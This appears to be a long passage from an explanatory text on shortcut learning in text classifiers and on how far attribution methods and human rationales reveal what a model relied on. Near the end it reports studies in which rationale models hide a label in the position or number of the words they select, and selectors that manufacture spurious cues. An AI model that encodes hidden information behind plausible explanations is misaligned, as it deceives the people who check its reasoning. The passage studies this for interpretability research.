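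GPT-5.5 solved 83.2 per cent of the puzzles that this rule gets wrong, compared with 88.8 per cent of all the puzzles. The older Llama3-70B solved 49.1 per cent of them, compared with 64.6 per cent overall. People did slightly better on these puzzles than on the rest, although there were only 18 participants with seven puzzles each. The drops don't prove that the models used overlap, because about four-fifths of these puzzles have the answer "true" or "false". The models were worse at puzzles with those answers in general, since they answered "uncertain" too often.

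Some dataset builders now check for this shortcut before they publish. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a collection about Southeast Asian cultures, tested a rule that predicts the label from word overlap alone. The rule's weighted F1, a score that reflects both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was 57 per cent before filtering and 40 per cent on the hard version that was released. Overlap seems to help current models on other material too. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do worse on metaphorical sentence pairs with less overlap, though they also tended to do worse on longer sentences.

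### Small edits that flip the label

HANS tests only the three rules its designers thought of. Another approach is to change an existing text just enough to flip its correct label, and see whether the model's label flips too. This doesn't require guessing the shortcut, because the edit leaves most accidental features in place. For example, when "A dull , lifeless film that wastes its cast ?" becomes "A sharp , lively film that rewards its cast ?", a model that relies only on the punctuation, the length or the word "film" will give both versions the same label.

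Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the verdicts of about 2,500 film reviews while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie ..." to "one of the wildest" and gave the film 8 stars. The researchers call the result *counterfactually augmented data* because each new review shows what the text might have said if its label had been different. They trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews and tested them on both original and edited reviews, then trained them again with the edited reviews added.

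| Classifier | Trained on originals: accuracy on originals | Trained on originals: accuracy on edited reviews | Trained on both: accuracy on originals | Trained on both: accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, which weighs individual words | 80.0% | 51.0% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that reads words in order | 79.3% | 55.7% | 81.5% | 92.0% |
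| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The word-weighing classifier's accuracy fell to chance level on the edited reviews. BERT's fell by only about five points, perhaps because it had already learned from a lot of other text where the same accidental patterns did not hold. Adding edited reviews to the training data helped by more than just increasing the amount of data. When the word-weighing classifier learned from twice as many original reviews instead, it still got only 54.3 per cent of the edited ones right.

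The edited reviews help because people leave irrelevant words alone. In the original reviews, "romantic" predicted a positive label, and "horror" and "script" predicted a negative one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so each tends to appear in both the positive and the negative version of a review and no longer predicts the label. Kaushik and colleagues also found that training on original and edited reviews together usually worked better on other kinds of text than training on the same number of original reviews. For example, it raised BERT's accuracy on Amazon product reviews from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent.

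The same method gives better evidence about NLI models than the split into easy and hard pairs. Workers rewrote premises to change the label and left the hypotheses unchanged. A model given only the hypotheses got 69.0 per cent of the original SNLI pairs right but 15.4 per cent of the pairs with rewritten premises, less than half the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. We would expect this, since the label that the hypothesis suggests is now usually wrong. BERT, which was given both sentences and had been trained on all of SNLI, fell from 90.4 to 54.3 per cent. The rewritten premises may be somewhat harder to understand, but such a large fall suggests that BERT relied on the hypothesis far more than it should have.

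*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses edited texts only for testing, and experts rather than crowd workers made the edits. A *contrast set* is a group of slightly edited versions of one test text, most of which have a different correct label from the original. A model is *consistent* on a contrast set if it labels the original and every edited version correctly, which makes consistency a stricter measure than accuracy. On pairs like the one about the cast, Model B would label exactly one review in each pair correctly, so its accuracy would be 50 per cent and its consistency zero.

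The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 93.8 per cent on the ordinary test and 84.2 per cent on the edited reviews, and it was consistent on 77.8 per cent of the sets. People scored about 94 per cent on both kinds of review, so the edited ones were no harder for them to judge. The largest drop was on questions that require arithmetic or ordering events in a passage, where the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Most edits took between one and three minutes, so a thousand would take roughly one working week.

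### Identity terms and edits that should not flip the label

Some edits to a text should not change the classifier's label. Testing for this matters in hate speech detection, because names for groups of people often occur in abuse. Suppose a platform trains a classifier on 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hateful. The word "gay" occurs in 30 of the hateful posts and in 27 of the others, where people are mostly writing about themselves or their friends. About 53 per cent of the posts with the word are therefore hateful, compared with 10 per cent of all posts. A classifier that has learned this association may label "I am a gay man" as hate speech.

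Labelling all 57 posts hateful is more accurate than labelling them all harmless, because 30 of them are hateful and 27 are harmless. Wrongly removing all 27 harmless posts would affect less than 0.3 per cent of the collection, but the harm would fall entirely on people who mention being gay, who are among those the rules against hate speech are meant to protect.

Kaushik and colleagues cite 2018 research by Dixon and colleagues as showing how imbalances in training data lead to unintended bias of this kind. To test for it, we can swap the identity term and keep the rest of the sentence. If a classifier labels "I am a gay man" hateful and "I am a tall man" harmless, it is relying on the identity term. A program can easily make many such swaps. Kaushik and colleagues describe one that exchanges gendered words, changing "the doctor ran because he is late" to "the doctor ran because she is late".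 Edits that should flip the label are much harder to automate because, as Gardner and colleagues observe, a program would usually need to be able to do the task already to make them.

Someone still has to check that the swap leaves the correct label unchanged. Replacing "refugees" with "mosquitoes" in "We should get rid of the refugees" turns a hateful post into a harmless one, so the group name is part of the evidence. A classifier that ignored all identity terms would pass the test with "I am a gay man" but miss this kind of abuse.

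### New data without the accident

A classifier can be accurate on its original collection but much less accurate on other texts. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on posts from the atheism and Christianity newsgroups described in the previous section, and it labelled 94.0 per cent of the held-out posts correctly. On web pages about the same two subjects, 819 for each, its accuracy was 57.3 per cent, not much better than chance.

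Much of the problem came from the message headers. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion, appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism group. Without the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters. Both cues also appeared in the held-back posts, so the ordinary test could not reveal them.

The researchers also trained a second classifier after removing many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. Its accuracy was lower on the newsgroups (88.6 per cent) but higher on the web pages (69.0 per cent).

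Testing a classifier on new data can reveal its reliance on any accidental cue that is missing from that data, including cues nobody has thought of. But a drop in accuracy does not show what caused it. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in length, style and vocabulary as well as in their headers. The cleaned classifier still lost almost 20 points on the web pages, and the figures alone do not show how much of that loss came from remaining accidental cues and how much from words missing from its training data.

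### Predictive cues that current models do not use

Language models can now classify texts from written instructions without training on the collection, so they have less opportunity to learn its accidental patterns. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested how much difference this makes. The models had to read a log of an AI agent's steps and pick the one where it went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's designers had caused an error at a chosen step, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stopped there. The rule "pick the last step that contains reasoning" was right 99.7 per cent of the time.

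Two small language models trained on these logs scored between 99.7 and 100 per cent. GPT-4.1, which had only instructions, scored 58.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57.2. The researchers then added plausible reasoning to the empty steps after the error, which moved the cue but left the error where it was. The trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost about 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Some of these smaller losses may have occurred because the extra text was distracting, since a simple classifier that could not detect where the reasoning stopped also lost 9 points.

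The trained models' accuracy collapsed, but they rarely moved their answer to the new last step. They relied on the cue, and a test that counted only answers that followed it to its new position would not have detected that reliance.

Classifiers with similar accuracy can therefore rely on very different evidence. On another collection, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read only one step at a time each got 82 of 163 logs right, but only 36 of those logs were the same. The single-step classifier did better on errors that researchers had inserted, but on naturally occurring errors GPT-4.1 got 54.5 per cent right and the classifier 20.0 per cent. This is encouraging for models that work from instructions, though the experiments cover only a few models and one kind of task. A company that trains a model on its own labelled texts still runs the risk that HANS exposed in 2019.

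### What passing a test rules out

A failed test can show that a model relies on something it should not, but a pass is weaker evidence. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a model draws the line between labels in the wrong place but not that it draws it in the right place. No set of edits covers every possible text, and neither does HANS or new data.

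How much a pass rules out depends on the test. A model that passes HANS does not follow the three rules on the kinds of sentences HANS contains, but it could follow some other rule. For example, BERT passed the full test after its extra training but probably relied on new shortcuts when some templates were missing. If swapping the question mark for a full stop does not change a review classifier's output, the classifier does not rely on that question mark, but it could still rely on the comma or the length of the review. Researchers can be surer of what they are testing when they plant the cue themselves, as Herrewijnen and colleagues did with punctuation.

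A small edit that changes the correct label rules out more. If a model labels both versions correctly, something in the edit changed its prediction, so the model cannot be relying only on what the versions share. It may still rely partly on the question mark, as long as the edit outweighs it.

A pass also does not show that the model used the evidence a person would cite. The edit to the running example changes "dull", "lifeless" and "wastes" together, so a model that had learned only one of them would pass. In the review of the sports film, a model could ignore the insult and use the star rating. Edits can also leave traces. In experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT distinguished edited film reviews from originals 77.3 per cent of the time, so a model trained on both might learn patterns in how people edit.

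People also choose different words to edit. When two workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25 per cent on average. A model that responds correctly to one worker's edit may be relying on words the other would have left alone. To find out whether a model relies on the words a particular annotator marked, we have to test those words, for example by deleting them and measuring how much the probability of the label falls.

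## Estimating which words a model relied on

A developer can test a suspicion about particular words by deleting them, but a developer with no suspicion needs a method that covers the whole text. An *attribution method* gives each word a score for its estimated contribution to a prediction. A tool can display these scores as a heat map, with darker colours for higher scores. The table lists the main methods, along with models that select their evidence before they classify.

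| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | The model's probability for a label, with and without each word | A score for each word, which can be negative |
| Input gradients | The text and the model's internal numbers | A measure of how sensitive the output is to each word |
| LIME | The model's probabilities on many copies of the text with random words missing | Weights for a handful of words |
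| SHAP | The model's probabilities on many combinations of the text's words | Scores that add up to the prediction, measured from a baseline |
| Attention weights | The weights a model computes as it reads the text | A share of attention for each token |
| Select-then-predict models | The text | A label and the words that the final classifier saw |

### Deletion and gradients

The simplest method removes one word at a time. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) define a word's importance as the probability of the predicted label on the full text minus the probability of the same label without that word.

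Importance scores make it easy to spot the shortcut used by the five-review classifier from the first section, retrained with question marks. On the running example, the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.652. Without the question mark the probability falls to 0.372, so the question mark's importance is 0.280. Without "film" it rises to 0.826, so the importance of "film" is −0.174, which means the word counted against the label. The other eight tokens score zero because the classifier ignores them.

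Deletion takes one run of the model per word, which is slow for long texts. It also fails when words duplicate each other's effect. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if a review contains "dull", "lifeless" or both, and 0.50 if it contains neither. In a review with both, removing either word leaves the probability at 0.95, so each word scores zero, even though removing both would lower the probability to 0.50.

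Gradients are a faster alternative. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The *input gradient* consists of the rates at which the output would change if each of these numbers changed slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce the rates for every word. Feng and colleagues multiply each rate by the matching number in the embedding and add up the results for each word, which approximates the effect of deleting it. In their experiments, this method selected the same words for removal as actual deletion did.

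A gradient describes only very small changes, and deleting a word is a larger one. Researchers also have to combine a word's hundreds of rates into one score, for example by taking their average or their combined length (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the rates are +3 and −3, the average is zero but the length is about 4.2. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared the two methods on a combined quality scale from 0 to 1. For BERT on pairs of sentences, gradients multiplied by the embedding scored 0.364 with averaging and 0.796 with length. But length is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word counted for the label or against it.

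### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro and colleagues used a method of their own, LIME, to discover that their newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". LIME needs no access to the inside of a model. To explain a prediction, it goes through four steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with some words missing at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the label.
3. Fit a simple formula that estimates this probability by adding up a fixed weight for each word present.
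4. Report the weights of a small number of words, such as ten.

In the third step, LIME chooses the weights that minimise the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all copies *z*. Here *f*(*z*) is the model's probability, *g*(*z*) is the formula's estimate, and π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original, so errors on those copies count more. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction of a fairly large classifier took less than three seconds on a laptop.

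The formula adds up separate weights, so it describes a model poorly if the effect of one word depends on another. For the model that looks for "dull" or "lifeless", the second word matters only when the first is missing, and no pair of fixed weights captures that. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be unable to give a faithful explanation in such cases, but point out that it can still measure how well the formula fits. The formula also records only which words are present, so it cannot show that a model relies on their order. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's procedure has its own sources of uncertainty. For example, a second run can produce different weights because the copies are random.

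SHAP handles duplicated evidence better. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the words of a review to an empty text one at a time, in random order, and noting how much each word changes the probability when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For a text of *n* words, this is

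φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of words that leaves out word *i*, and |*S*| is the number of words in the set. With "dull" and "lifeless", whichever word arrives first raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, and the other adds nothing. Each word therefore scores 0.225, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.45.

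Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores and the baseline must add up to the model's output. An absent feature must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three conditions.

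The number of combinations doubles with each added token, from 1,024 for a text of ten tokens to more than a billion for a text of 30, so software has to estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure can do this if it weights the copies in a particular way. SHAP must also replace the missing words. In principle, it averages the model's output over likely ways of filling them in, but common approximations treat each word as independent of the rest. Words in a sentence are not independent, so the model may have to classify combinations that nobody would write.

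### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already produces them when it classifies a text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested mostly small networks that process a text in both directions and produce a list of numbers for each position. The attention weights, which add up to one, set how much each position counts in the weighted average of these lists that determines the label. A large weight on "waste" therefore seems to show that the model relied heavily on that word.

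If attention weights showed which words a model relied on, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace found that on film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30. Changing the weights would also be expected to change the prediction. In one negative review, the model gave a lot of attention to "waste", but they found weights that favoured "was" instead and left the output unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights typically moved the output for that review by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that presenting high-attention words as the reason for a prediction can mislead.

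Their explanation is that the numbers at each position mix in information from the other words, so attention to "was" may partly be attention to "waste". In simpler models without this mixing, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews was about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the swapped weights. The parts of a model that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of the network, so replacing the weights by hand, one review at a time, does not show that any trained model would produce the new ones. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation without it being the only one.

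To test this, they trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using different attention. They succeeded, but the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words predict the label. In Model B's training data, however, the question mark also predicts the label, so weights that do well on this test may still highlight bad evidence.

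The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the alternative weights are a problem for anyone seeking the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Jain and Wallace agree that a prediction may have several valid explanations, and that gradients and deletion are not ground truth either. Naim and Asher (2024) continue the theoretical argument in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*. They reject the formal case against attention and isolate a component of attention that they find plays a causal role in the output.

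*Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a more practical question from Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when other measures of importance already exist. Someone who wants to know what Model B relies on seems to have no good reason to worry, because they can test that directly by replacing the question mark and running the model again.

### Why a plausible highlight can hide wrong evidence

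If a tool explains Model B's prediction by highlighting the annotator's three words, the developer has no reason to test the punctuation and may well release the model. If a second tool highlights the punctuation, a developer who prefers the tool with the more sensible highlights will choose the first and miss the fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe classifiers with an extra component that writes explanations and is trained on examples written by people. The component learns to write explanations that people find plausible, but these may not match what the classifier did.

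They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether explanations help people. They imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the predictions with highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

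Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers who do try to test faithfulness rely on three assumptions, often without stating them:

- **Same predictions, same reasoning.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- **Similar inputs, similar reasoning.** When a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be too.
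- **Separate contributions.** Some parts of a text matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Heat maps need this assumption because they give each word a single number.

Jacovi and Goldberg list these assumptions without endorsing them, and the examples so far show why. Model A and Model B can agree on every review in a test set while relying on different words, so the first assumption is safe only if "the same predictions" means the same predictions on every possible text. The model that looks for "dull" or "lifeless" violates the third assumption. The attention dispute was also partly about assumptions, since Jain and Wallace relied on the second and Wiegreffe and Pinter more on the first.

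An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics can always find some input on which it is wrong. They therefore want researchers to measure *how* faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of text. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores that measure faithfulness by degree. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a model gives its predicted label on the full text *x*. Let *m*(*r*) be the probability when the model sees only a rationale *r*, and *m*(*x* without *r*) the probability when it sees everything else. Then

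sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a *low* score is good. A sufficiency score near zero means that the rationale is enough by itself. A high comprehensiveness score means that the model needed the rationale. Either score is negative when the model becomes more confident after losing part of the text.

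Suppose Model B gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on the running example. The probability is 0.60 when the input is only the human rationale ("dull lifeless wastes") and 0.90 when the input is only the rest ("A , film that its cast ?"). Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The three words alone are not enough to produce Model B's original probability, and removing them barely lowers it. The table adds made-up figures for the question mark and for Model A.

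| Model | Words tested | Full text | Those words only | Those words removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | "dull", "lifeless", "wastes" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Model B | the question mark | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Model A | "dull", "lifeless", "wastes" | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

The scores mean different things depending on who chose the words. If a tool highlighted "dull", "lifeless" and "wastes" to explain Model B, the scores of 0.35 and 0.05 show that the tool's explanation is unfaithful. If an annotator marked the words, nobody has claimed that Model B used them, so the same scores instead show a fault in Model B, which relies little on the evidence a human marked.

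Similarly, a tool that highlights the question mark scores well for describing Model B accurately, but that score does not make the question mark better evidence. Good scores for a model's own highlights show that the highlights are faithful, but they do not show that the model is right for the right reasons.

When the words come from an annotator, they are evidence for the correct label, but the formulas use the label the model predicted. If a model wrongly labels the review positive, deleting "dull" may make it more confident in "positive". Comprehensiveness is then negative, although the model treated "dull" as a sign of a bad review. Using the probability of the correct label avoids this problem.

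The two tests can also be combined in a small Shapley calculation that treats the human rationale as one block and the rest of the review as another. Suppose Model B gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 on an empty text. The rationale raises that probability by 0.10 if it is added first and 0.05 if it is added last, an average of 0.075. The rest of the review raises it by 0.40 if added first and 0.35 if added last, an average of 0.375. The rationale therefore accounts for a sixth of the total rise.

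Attribution methods score every word instead of choosing a rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and averaged the drops in probability. They compared three methods on one BERT-based classifier of film reviews. The table also shows how well the scores matched human rationales.

| Method | Match with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
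|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched the human rationales best, while LIME barely beat random scores. But removing the words LIME ranked highest affected the model more than removing those attention ranked highest. On sentence pairs from SNLI, however, LIME did best on both plausibility and faithfulness.

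### Where these estimates go wrong

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both depend on how the model responds to texts with parts removed. People don't normally write texts like "A , film that its cast ?", and a model that was not trained on such texts may respond to them oddly.

Feng and colleagues showed that models can respond oddly when words are deleted. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. For a model that answered questions about a passage, they shortened only the question. When they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. By the formula above, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the 0 that the full question would get. People scored about 81 on the full questions and 32 on the shortened ones.

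Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the models, which have not learned to assign low confidence to nonsensical inputs. Training them further to be uncertain on shortened inputs helped somewhat. It raised the average length of the shortest questions that kept the model's answer from 2.3 words to 5.0, without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. Without such training, a low sufficiency score may show only that the model is overconfident about fragments.

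The same weakness allows people to manipulate the scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised a model's scores on both measures without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. They exploited the differences between extracts, leftovers and whole texts. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends testing with altered texts that resemble the model's training data. In the running example, replacing the question mark with a full stop is a fairer test than leaving a gap.

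Duplicated evidence can make these scores misleading too. Suppose Model C gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if it finds either the annotator's words or a question mark, and 0.50 if it finds neither. On the running example, both scores for the human rationale are zero, because the words are enough for the prediction but not needed when the question mark is present. Comprehensiveness alone would suggest that Model C ignores the words, and sufficiency alone would suggest that it uses them properly. Deleting the words and the question mark together would reveal the duplication, but only someone who already suspects the question mark is likely to try it.

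Different attribution methods can also give contradictory results for the same text. Atanasova and colleagues found this when they compared several methods on film reviews, tweets and sentence pairs, using three types of neural network. Gradient methods that scored words by vector length did best overall. LIME had the top combined score for BERT on sentence pairs (0.809), but for a small network that reads words in order, it did worse on film reviews than random scores (0.233 against 0.343). Deleting single words also did worse than random scores for BERT on film reviews (0.323 against 0.517). That may be because the reviews averaged over 800 tokens, so one word seldom made much difference.

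These combined scores include agreement with human rationales, so they do not measure faithfulness alone. But the studies also disagree on faithfulness itself. Atanasova and colleagues found gradients the most faithful, whereas LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets that DeYoung and colleagues tested. The two studies used different models, versions of the gradient method and scoring. A developer cannot simply adopt the winner of a comparison, and is better off treating a highlight as a hypothesis to test by editing the text.

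### Models that select their evidence first

All of these methods try to work out afterwards what a model used. A *select-then-predict* model is meant to make that unnecessary. Its *selector* reads the whole text and picks out some words, and its *predictor* sees only those words and assigns the label. Developers usually train the two parts together, rewarding correct labels and short selections, so training requires no human rationales. Words outside the selection cannot affect the predictor directly, so the selection seems guaranteed to be a faithful explanation.

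The design assumes that a short extract can justify a label by itself. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) shows that this assumption fails for questions that need common sense. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The rationale, which a person wrote rather than extracted, is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." A predictor that sees only the rationale has to choose an answer without knowing the question. Giving the predictor the question as well raised accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent on one version of the dataset and from 68.6 to 80.8 per cent on another. The gain was only one percentage point on sentence pairs, where the annotators had been told to write self-contained rationales.

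The selector can also create a spurious correlation that the data do not contain. In an example from *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the model correctly labelled a beer review as positive about the beer's appearance, but the selector chose a single full stop as the evidence.

For example, suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops, so the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the selector happens to pick a full stop from 60 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones. Of these 80 reviews, 75 per cent are positive, so the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. The selector reads the whole text and can distinguish positive from negative reviews. Because it is rewarded when the predictor is right, it learns to pick full stops from positive reviews even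 more often. P(positive | the selector picked a full stop) therefore rises above 0.75 as training continues, while P(positive | the review contains a full stop) remains 0.50.

Liu and colleagues also trained a selector to pick about 10 per cent of each beer review, without rewarding it for correct labels. A predictor trained on these more or less random snippets reached an accuracy of about 95 per cent. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, got only about 58 per cent on the same snippets, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised accidental patterns in the snippets. The experiment shows how easily a predictor learns from meaningless selections, but not how often the full-stop cycle occurs in practice, and Liu and colleagues say that they cherry-picked that example.

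Their remedy adds a third network, which searches each review for words that push the predictor towards the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat full stops as a sign of a positive review, this network can pick a full stop from a negative one. The predictor is then trained to give every label the same probability when those words are its input. Across six text datasets, this worked better than other recent select-then-predict methods.

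The selector can also decide the label itself and encode it in its choice of words. *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) lists some possible codes, such as choosing words from the start of the text for one label and from the end for the other. To test whether models can learn to do this, Holvoet used a task in which a model reads a claim and a document and decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim. The task should be impossible without the claim, and a model given only the documents got just 56 per cent right.

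Holvoet then penalised the selector for picking any word from the claim. Among the models that selected a tenth of the text, the best one picked nothing from the claim but still got 80 per cent right. The selected words must have carried information that the document alone did not provide. A separate BERT model, trained on full texts, got 49 per cent right from the same words, no better than guessing. The penalty pushed the models towards this behaviour, but some models trained without it also selected only 2 to 4 per cent of the claim and got 75 to 77 per cent right.

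The words such a model selects could be sensible ones, with the label hidden in their number or position. Even though the highlight would look plausible and the predictor received only those words, a reader would be wrong about why the system chose the label. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any other.

One such test compares a model with an independent predictor. Holvoet also used this comparison in training, penalising the model when its output differed from the independent predictor's on the same words. With a fifth of the text selected, the accuracy gap between the two shrank from 7 percentage points to 1. However, the overlap between the selections and the passages that people had marked fell slightly, from 0.28 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match.

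## Marking human evidence and scoring a model against it

To compare a model's evidence with a person's, researchers need texts in which people have marked the words they used as evidence, and a score for how well those words match the model's. Choices about the marking and the scoring can raise or lower the result even when the model stays the same.

### Asking people for their evidence

Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to "mark enough rationales to provide convincing support" for a film review's label, but told them not to go out of their way to find everything. Annotators could skim a plot summary, for example, even if they missed something. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, highlighting an average of 8.55 passages in each.

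Annotators interpreted "enough" differently. When four people marked a smaller set of reviews, the least thorough averaged 5.0 passages per review and the most thorough 11.4. The most thorough annotator marked at least part of 80 per cent of the least thorough one's passages, while the least thorough marked at least part of only 40 per cent of the most thorough one's. Much of the difference was therefore in how long each person kept marking passages.

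Three of the four annotators took roughly twice as long to label a review and mark its evidence as they took just to label it. The fourth took more than four times as long. Zaidan and colleagues point out that people have to find some evidence anyway to choose a label, so the extra work is mostly in making that evidence explicit.

Annotators can justify a label they have been given, or choose a label and then justify it. The 1,800 reviews came with known labels, and *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) notes that most rationale collections work this way. Its own annotators justified labels they had chosen. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) describes a third procedure, in which annotators read a claim and five pieces of evidence, mark the relevant words, and then choose a label. Weeks later, they marked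 three of the items again so that the researchers could check each annotator's consistency.

Giving annotators the correct label ensures that every text gets a rationale for that label, but some annotators may have to defend a label they would not have chosen. If annotators choose the label themselves, they can mark the same words as evidence for opposite labels. In the film-review study, one person labeled a review positive and marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence. Another wrongly labeled the review negative and marked part of the same passage.

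### Marking enough evidence and marking all of it

DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark puts seven existing datasets into a common format. The datasets differ greatly in how much of each text people marked as evidence.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length in tokens | Share of training text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% |
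| Evidence Inference | Whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly affect an outcome in a clinical trial | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question about a Wikipedia article is yes or no | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| FEVER | Whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct | 303 | 17.4% |
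| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | How two sentences from SNLI are related | 16 | 27.3% |

The marked passages also differ in size, averaging 1.8 tokens in e-SNLI, 7.7 in the film reviews and 110 in BoolQ. Size matters because a long passage contains many words that are not evidence. If annotators of film reviews had to mark whole sentences, the rationale for the running example would include all ten tokens, even the question mark. Model B's reliance on punctuation would then count as agreement with the human.

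Some datasets also restrict where annotators can mark evidence. In e-SNLI, when the correct label was "neutral", annotators could mark words only in the second sentence, the hypothesis. A model that ignores the premise will therefore seem to use evidence from the right sentence on every neutral pair.

DeYoung and colleagues define a rationale as enough evidence to support the label, but not necessarily all of it. For some test texts, they paid people to mark all the evidence. Ordinary rationales covered 7.5 per cent of the text in 150 film reviews, while exhaustive ones covered 19.1 per cent in 50 reviews. In Evidence Inference, the share rose from 1.4 to 4.5 per cent. Exhaustive marking is expensive. The medical professionals who did it for the clinical trials spent an average of 31 minutes on each article.

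A good model can score badly if annotators mark only some of the evidence. Suppose a review contains 12 words of real evidence and the annotator stops after marking six. A model that highlights all 12 appears to be wrong about half of them, and a model that highlights only the other six appears to have found none of the evidence.

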